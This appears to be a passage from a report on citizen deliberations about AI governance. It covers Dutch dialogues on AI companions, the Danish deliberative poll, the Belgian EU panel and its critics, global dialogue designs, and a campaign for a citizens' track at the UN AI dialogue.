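The institute developed the policy advice itself. It wants the government to tighten and enforce existing law, set limits on the sale of artificial intimacy, and pay attention to the social conditions that make a digital companion attractive. Some of these proposals are closer to the participants' views than others.

Many participants liked the idea of a register in which people could refuse to be simulated after death, and the institute also wants the law to give people that kind of control. In November 2025, however, the Dutch government considered it too early for further legal protection of dead people's privacy.

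The participants wanted stricter rules for therapy and grief apps than the Rathenau Instituut recommends. They thought that such apps should pass reliability tests, have no commercial provider and operate only under professional supervision. The institute acknowledges that this goes beyond the EU's AI Act, but in its recommendations it only advises politicians to explore how to protect vulnerable groups better.

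Participants disliked companies making money from grief and loneliness with AI companions, though one did not object to profit "within acceptable limits". The institute builds on this dislike and goes further, with a legal argument about human dignity. The law already forbids trade in the human body, even when the individual consents, because such trade degrades people in general. The institute wants lawmakers to work out comparable limits for products whose purpose is a relationship with a machine.

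This argument comes from legal scholars. It would also justify overruling people who freely choose an AI partner, which goes further than protecting vulnerable people, and some participants had defended a mourner's freedom to choose. The limit may still be a good idea, but a politician who cites the dialogues to support it should say that the institute, rather than the citizens, proposed it as a remedy for the unease they expressed.

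The institute's advice makes a "humane" digital society the central task for policy. Its researchers had already asked participants what a humane digital society would look like, so it is not surprising that the answers fit under that heading.

The advice on social conditions follows the conversations more closely. Participants said that regulating chatbots treats a symptom while loneliness grows, so the institute wants the ministries for social affairs and health to become involved in digital policy. It also proposes guidance on using AI companions, modelled on the Dutch guideline for healthy screen use. It admits that this part of its advice is the least developed.

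The institute had four panel members, two teachers and three contacts from host organisations, all of whom had been at the sessions, read its findings and comment on whether they recognised them. The researchers changed the text where necessary. Four out of 96 panel members is a limited check, but most of the Danish consultations had no similar one. The check matters here because all five authors had also moderated sessions, and moderators' reports were one of the main records of what people said.

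The ministry that asked for the programme is the obvious recipient of the advice, and the institute planned to involve policymakers in the dialogues and discuss the results with politicians. No decision can yet be traced to the dialogues. The register for refusing digital simulation would be a good test of their influence, because it is specific enough for outsiders to see whether the government creates one.

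## Do larger and international deliberations on AI give firmer results, and do they influence policy?

The Danish deliberative poll of February 2024 had 356 participants, so one person changing their mind would have moved a result by 0.3 percentage points, compared with almost four in the Norwegian workshop. Having more participants reduces that kind of error, but it doesn't affect who agrees to take part, who writes the questions or whether anyone in government acts on the answers.

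### The Danish deliberative poll

The foundation TrygFonden organised the poll with the Danish digital ministry, the polling company Verian, the political scientist Kasper Møller Hansen and the Digital Democracy Centre at the University of Southern Denmark. No EPTA member was among the organisers.

According to TrygFonden's *Afrapportering på folkehøring* (2024), more than 25,000 randomly selected Danes received a first questionnaire, which also served to recruit participants. Participants received briefing material checked by university researchers, then spent a weekend in Nyborg discussing AI in working life, welfare, digital security, and democracy and the media. In groups of up to 20, mostly led by schoolteachers, they wrote questions for panels of researchers and representatives of organisations. Participants answered surveys at recruitment in January, on arrival and at the end.

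| Participants who | At recruitment | On arrival | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI | 68% | 80% | 88% |
| Neither support nor oppose it | 23% | 15% | 8% |
| Expect AI to bring new forms of misinformation | 80% | not reported | 91% |
| Doubt that society can handle AI-assisted crime | 61% | not reported | 65% |

Support rose by 20 points, 12 of them before the participants met and eight during the weekend. TrygFonden suggests that the earlier rise came from participants reading the material, talking to people they knew and paying more attention to the subject. More of them had also tried AI by the time they met (58%, up from 48%). Unlike the Norwegian poll, the surveys had no control group to help rule out other causes of the rise, because only participants answered the second and third.

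Worry about misinformation grew along with support. Worry about digital crime grew much less, by four points or about 14 people. TrygFonden also combined six questions into an index of how comfortable participants felt about AI. The average barely moved (0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5), but the most and least comfortable participants both moved towards the middle. TrygFonden takes this as a sign that democratic conversation brings people closer together. That may be so, but people with extreme scores on a first survey tend to score less extremely on a second even if nothing has happened in between. A control group would have helped to separate the two effects.

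The demand for rules was strong too. TrygFonden reports that 83% wanted legislation to limit the use of AI, although the bars in its chart add up to 93%. In the wider sample of up to 1,563 people who answered the first questionnaire, 76% already saw a need for regulation, so support for it predated the deliberation in Nyborg. At the same time, 84% opposed a pause in AI development, and 91% thought Denmark risked falling behind if it didn't invest in using AI. Participants evidently saw no contradiction between using AI more and regulating it.

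Each participant could also write up to three recommendations to the ministry. The largest group, 36%, was about AI education, critical thinking and equal opportunities. Education was not one of the four subjects the organisers had chosen, and the briefing material did not cover it directly. Participants in a poll can therefore raise subjects the organisers did not plan, if the poll allows free-text answers.

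TrygFonden's report calls the participants "the Danes" throughout. TrygFonden argues that they resembled the population at the start, so their final views are those the population would hold if everyone could learn about AI and discuss it. But the participants differed considerably from the population in age and region. People aged 60 or over made up 47% of participants but 33% of Danish adults, while people under 50 made up 34% of participants but 50% of adults. The Copenhagen region had 19% of the participants and 32% of the population. TrygFonden acknowledges that ethnic minorities and people with fewer resources were under-represented.

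The organisers compared participants' first answers with those of the wider sample and found them mostly similar, which makes it less likely that the participants began with unusual opinions. The comparison can't show how the missing people would have reacted to the same weekend. A young Copenhagener who uses AI every day may well learn different things from it than a retired participant who first tried AI in January. The general finding of broad support combined with a demand for rules probably holds among Danes more widely. But 88% is not a reliable estimate of the share of Danes who support AI, especially because most Danes have not spent a weekend discussing it.

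The ministry had helped to organise the poll and the recommendations were addressed to it, so the results had an unusually direct route to government. But the report came out in the same month as the event, too early to record what the ministry did with the recommendations.

### The Belgian panel on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. No EPTA member helped organise the panel, but it has an indirect connection with Danish practice. Bjørn Bedsted of the Danish Board of Technology helped design the Conference on the Future of Europe (2021–2022), in which hundreds of randomly selected citizens from all member states met in four panels. The European Commission then began holding its own panels, organised by a consortium that included the Board and Missions Publiques, a citizen participation consultancy. Missions Publiques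 went on to organise the Belgian panel with the Belgian foreign ministry and two other firms, Glassroots and VO Citizen.

Sixty randomly selected Belgians met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April 2024. They saw a demonstration of 15 uses of AI, heard from experts, worked in small groups and voted on their conclusions. The organisers asked for broad "visions" rather than recommendations, and the panel produced nine key messages. According to *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, from the Belgian presidency of the European Union, these call for responsible and ambitious AI that serves everyone's interests and leaves nobody behind.

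The panel was meant to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029. Its members presented their nine messages on 25 May, and EU leaders adopted the agenda on 27 June, so the messages had only about a month to influence it. At the presentation, the Belgian prime minister told the panel that it was now up to politicians to continue the work. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the Commission, said she hoped future presidencies would hold panels too. Both praised the exercise, but the presidency's account of the event mentions no commitment to act on any of the messages.

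### Did the organisers steer the result?

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue that panels like this one do more to win support for existing policy than to let citizens shape it. "Citizenwashing" is their word for consulting the public for show. They attended all the sessions of the Belgian panel and of an earlier Commission panel on virtual worlds, though in Belgium they could observe only the French-speaking working groups. They also took field notes, talked to organisers and participants, and analysed the experts' affiliations and the final texts.

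They first criticise how the Belgian organisers framed the debate. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe and stressed that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China. Whether to develop it was not up for discussion. Participants received no introductory briefing, but received a list of books and films that included *Black Mirror* and books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division.

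The choice of experts is more troubling. There were over 40, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or digital rights groups among them. Organisers told Petit and Oleart that they had changed the line-up for the last session to restore the balance, because participants had been very critical of AI in the early sessions. A moderator cut off a participant who pointed out that the discussion of AI in warfare kept returning to Ukraine and left out Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. The expert briefly took up the point later.

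In the final texts, the participants' observations often mention risks, but the visions concentrate on European leadership, private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships. Petit and Oleart see this as the process reproducing the interests of large technology companies. This is harder to establish than the change of experts, because citizens may want investment without having been steered towards it. In the Danish poll, which had different organisers and material, 81% wanted Danish companies to use more AI. To tell whether the experts persuaded the participants or merely agreed with them, someone would have to run a similar panel with different experts.

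Still, replacing experts because participants are too critical is a serious fault, whatever the participants later wrote. A Danish consensus conference makes this more difficult because the lay panel has a say in choosing the experts. The Belgian panel took random selection and weekends of discussion from the European panels, but its members had less control over the agenda than the dozen or so members of a Danish panel in the 1990s.

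The Danish Board of Technology, an EPTA member, shares responsibility for the Commission's panel because it was in the consortium. In early 2023, 150 citizens from across the EU spent three weekends on virtual worlds, one of them online in a purpose-built virtual world. They were asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". At the second session, they watched a promotional film from the carmaker Renault without critical commentary. When they questioned experts, an improvisational theatre group gave comic answers alongside the real ones. In the last working session, one participant still had to ask what the metaverse was.

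The panel agreed on 23 recommendations. One mentions binding legislation and one mentions penalties for companies. The Commission's policy paper on virtual worlds, published in July 2023, acknowledges the panel and cites some of its recommendations, which counts as uptake. But Petit and Oleart found that the Commission cited the recommendations mainly where they supported its own arguments. A point on which the citizens changed the Commission's mind would be much better evidence of influence, but Petit and Oleart do not identify one.

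### World Wide Views and "We, the Internet"

At the global level, the best-known Danish contribution is World Wide Views. Its 2009 meetings on climate, with about 4,000 people in 38 countries, all took place on 26 September, before that year's UN climate summit in Copenhagen. They worked like this:

1. The Board prepared one set of information material and questions, and partners in each country translated it.
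2. Each partner recruited about 100 people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds.
3. On the day, participants watched a short film on each theme and discussed it in small groups with a moderator.
4. After each discussion, they voted individually on multiple-choice questions. They also wrote recommendations of their own.
5. The partners put the votes online, where anyone could compare one country with another.

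The main attraction of the format is that identical questions make the countries comparable. However, organisers in Copenhagen have to decide in advance what people in 38 countries will vote on. If a small island state and a country of a billion people each send 100 participants, the worldwide total gives both equal weight, so it doesn't measure the opinion of the world's population.

The Board used the format again for biodiversity in 2012 and for climate and energy in 2015, but apparently never for AI. Its cross-border exercise on AI, EuropeSay, covered only the EU and was not held on the same date everywhere.

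The AI-related project most similar to World Wide Views is "We, the Internet", a series of citizen dialogues on the future of the internet that Missions Publiques led. Participants had limited time for AI because they also discussed subjects such as personal data and disinformation. Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cites the project as proof that dialogues held in many places can inform technology policy, but names no decision that followed from it.

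A global citizens' dialogue on AI and metaverses was proposed in 2023 but does not seem to have taken place. The nearest thing to it is a plan by the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI to hold deliberative polls on AI in more than 100 countries, which had not moved beyond planning when Davies wrote his submission in 2026. The coalition includes UN agencies, governments, researchers and civil society groups.

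### Five designs for a global deliberation

Tim Davies works for Connected by Data, an organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say in how others use data and AI. It is not an EPTA member. In mid-2024 it held interviews and workshops on how citizens worldwide could deliberate on AI. The resulting report, Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, offers five designs:

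- **Review of summits and scientific reports.** A citizens' panel follows an official AI meeting or reads an expert report, then gives its own assessment.
- **An independent global assembly.** People from around the world learn about AI and deliberate together, outside any government's control.
- **Distributed dialogues.** Many local groups hold their own discussions, and organisers combine the findings.
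- **Collective intelligence.** Digital tools gather and sort contributions from large numbers of people.
- **Adding AI to other deliberations.** Someone pays for a session on AI in an assembly that is going to meet anyway.

Some of these designs have been tried on a small scale. During the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the People's Panel on AI spent four days following the summit's webcasts and fringe events, questioning experts who had attended and writing recommendations. The model for an assembly is a recent one on climate, linked to the COP30 summit in Brazil, in which 100 people from different countries each spent more than 40 hours learning. A group of 100 can question each other, unlike 4,000 people in separate rooms, but they are not a statistical sample of the world's population.

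The best evidence of influence comes from a distributed dialogue that was national rather than global. In 2025, the British education ministry commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions, and more than 1,000 students contributed within six weeks. The students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. According to Davies, this led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. Connected by Data worked on the project, so this is an organiser's account of its own success, but an outsider could check it by comparing the old and new standards.

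In this case, unlike most of the larger ones, a ministry had asked for the advice and was in a position to use it. The Danish youth dialogue used a very similar method, but its organisers had to look for a recipient for its advice afterwards. *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) argues for working below the national level. A city council that buys an AI system can change the contract, whereas at the global level it is often unclear who could carry out a recommendation.

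### The citizens' track at the UN

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, looked like a possible answer to that problem. The General Assembly set it up for governments and others to discuss international cooperation on AI. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

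A coalition that included Connected by Data wanted the UN to add a "citizens' track", a permanent link between public deliberations on AI and the official talks. In its submission, it asked the organisers to:

- have the UN's scientific panel on AI look into gaps in the evidence on public attitudes
- give findings from earlier citizen dialogues space at the venue, and consider speaking slots for people from them
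- connect citizens' meetings elsewhere by video, so that participants could question experts and officials in Geneva
- invite local assemblies around the world to discuss the dialogue's themes and report back in 2027
- find a place for a transnational citizens' assembly in later rounds

These modest requests would not oblige a government to adopt what citizens recommend. Most ask for what Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls "docking points", fixed moments at which officials hear and consider the results. Without them, an assembly can do excellent work but have nowhere to send its results.

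The campaign was visible in Geneva, but mostly outside the UN dialogue itself. It launched the track on 7 July at the Geneva Graduate Institute, outside the UN programme. The next day, after the dialogue had closed, it held a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters. It also had a stand at the AI for Good trade fair, where it showed a collection of more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI, according to Connected by Data (2026).

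The UN has not yet adopted the track. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means engagement with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The list does not mention deliberation by ordinary citizens.

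Organised groups also had trouble being heard. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the dialogue as a start but complained that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a separate meeting in Geneva that week criticised the lack of transparency about how outside contributions affect the results of such talks. Unless the UN discloses what it does with advice, nobody can trace whether it takes up recommendations from a citizens' track either.

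The campaign is now preparing for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and for an AI summit in Geneva the same year. In September 2026, it began workshops on a toolkit that would let communities hold their own assemblies on AI. One of the hosts, Arizona State University's CSPO, is drawing on its experience of participatory technology assessment, though EPTA itself is not represented. The supporters listed on the Citizens' Track on AI website include Missions Publiques and Deliberativa, which both worked with the Danish Board of Technology on the Commission's panels. The list does not include Democracy X or any other EPTA member.
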